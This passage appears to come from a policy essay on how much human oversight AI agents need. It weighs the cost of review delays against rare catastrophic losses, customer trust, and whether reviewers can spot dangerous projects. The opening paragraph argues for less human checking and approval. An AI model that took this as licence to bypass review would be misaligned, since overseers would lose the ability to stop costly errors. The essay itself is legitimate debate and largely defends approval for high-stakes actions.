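There is a good argument for less human oversight, and much of the evidence supports it. As AI improves, human corrections do more harm than they used to, and waiting for review uses up the time that agents save. Computers check mathematical proofs better than people do. Delay also harms people. Amodei, who is asking for a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If AI shortens the search for cures, a year of waiting means more deaths, and the people who die have no say in the decision.

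If the only aim were to get the most from a capable system on average, this would nearly settle the question for checking, at least in fields where machines already check better than people. It is less convincing for authorising, which is meant to prevent rare and very large losses. Suppose a needless stop delays work by one day and a disaster would set it back ten years. A reviewer who stops 100 sound projects for every dangerous one is wrong in 99% of those stops, but the needless stops lose only 100 days of work, while the useful one saves about 3,650.

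The argument also counts only the drawbacks of approval, but some customers won't use a system without it. If Reed is right that AI needs practice in the real economy, or Ding and Wang are right that it needs checked information from outside, then systems improve partly through use. Customers who trust a system let it do more, and it learns from the work. In that case, oversight could make AI more capable in the long run, though an unsupervised system that customers trusted anyway would get the same benefit sooner.

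All of this depends on whether the reviewer can recognise the dangerous project. If the reviewer can't tell it from the other hundred and stops projects at random, most of the danger gets through and the delays remain. A fixed waiting period applies to every sufficiently strong model, so it doesn't require that ability, but its value depends on whether anyone uses the 60 or 90 days to learn something that would change the decision.
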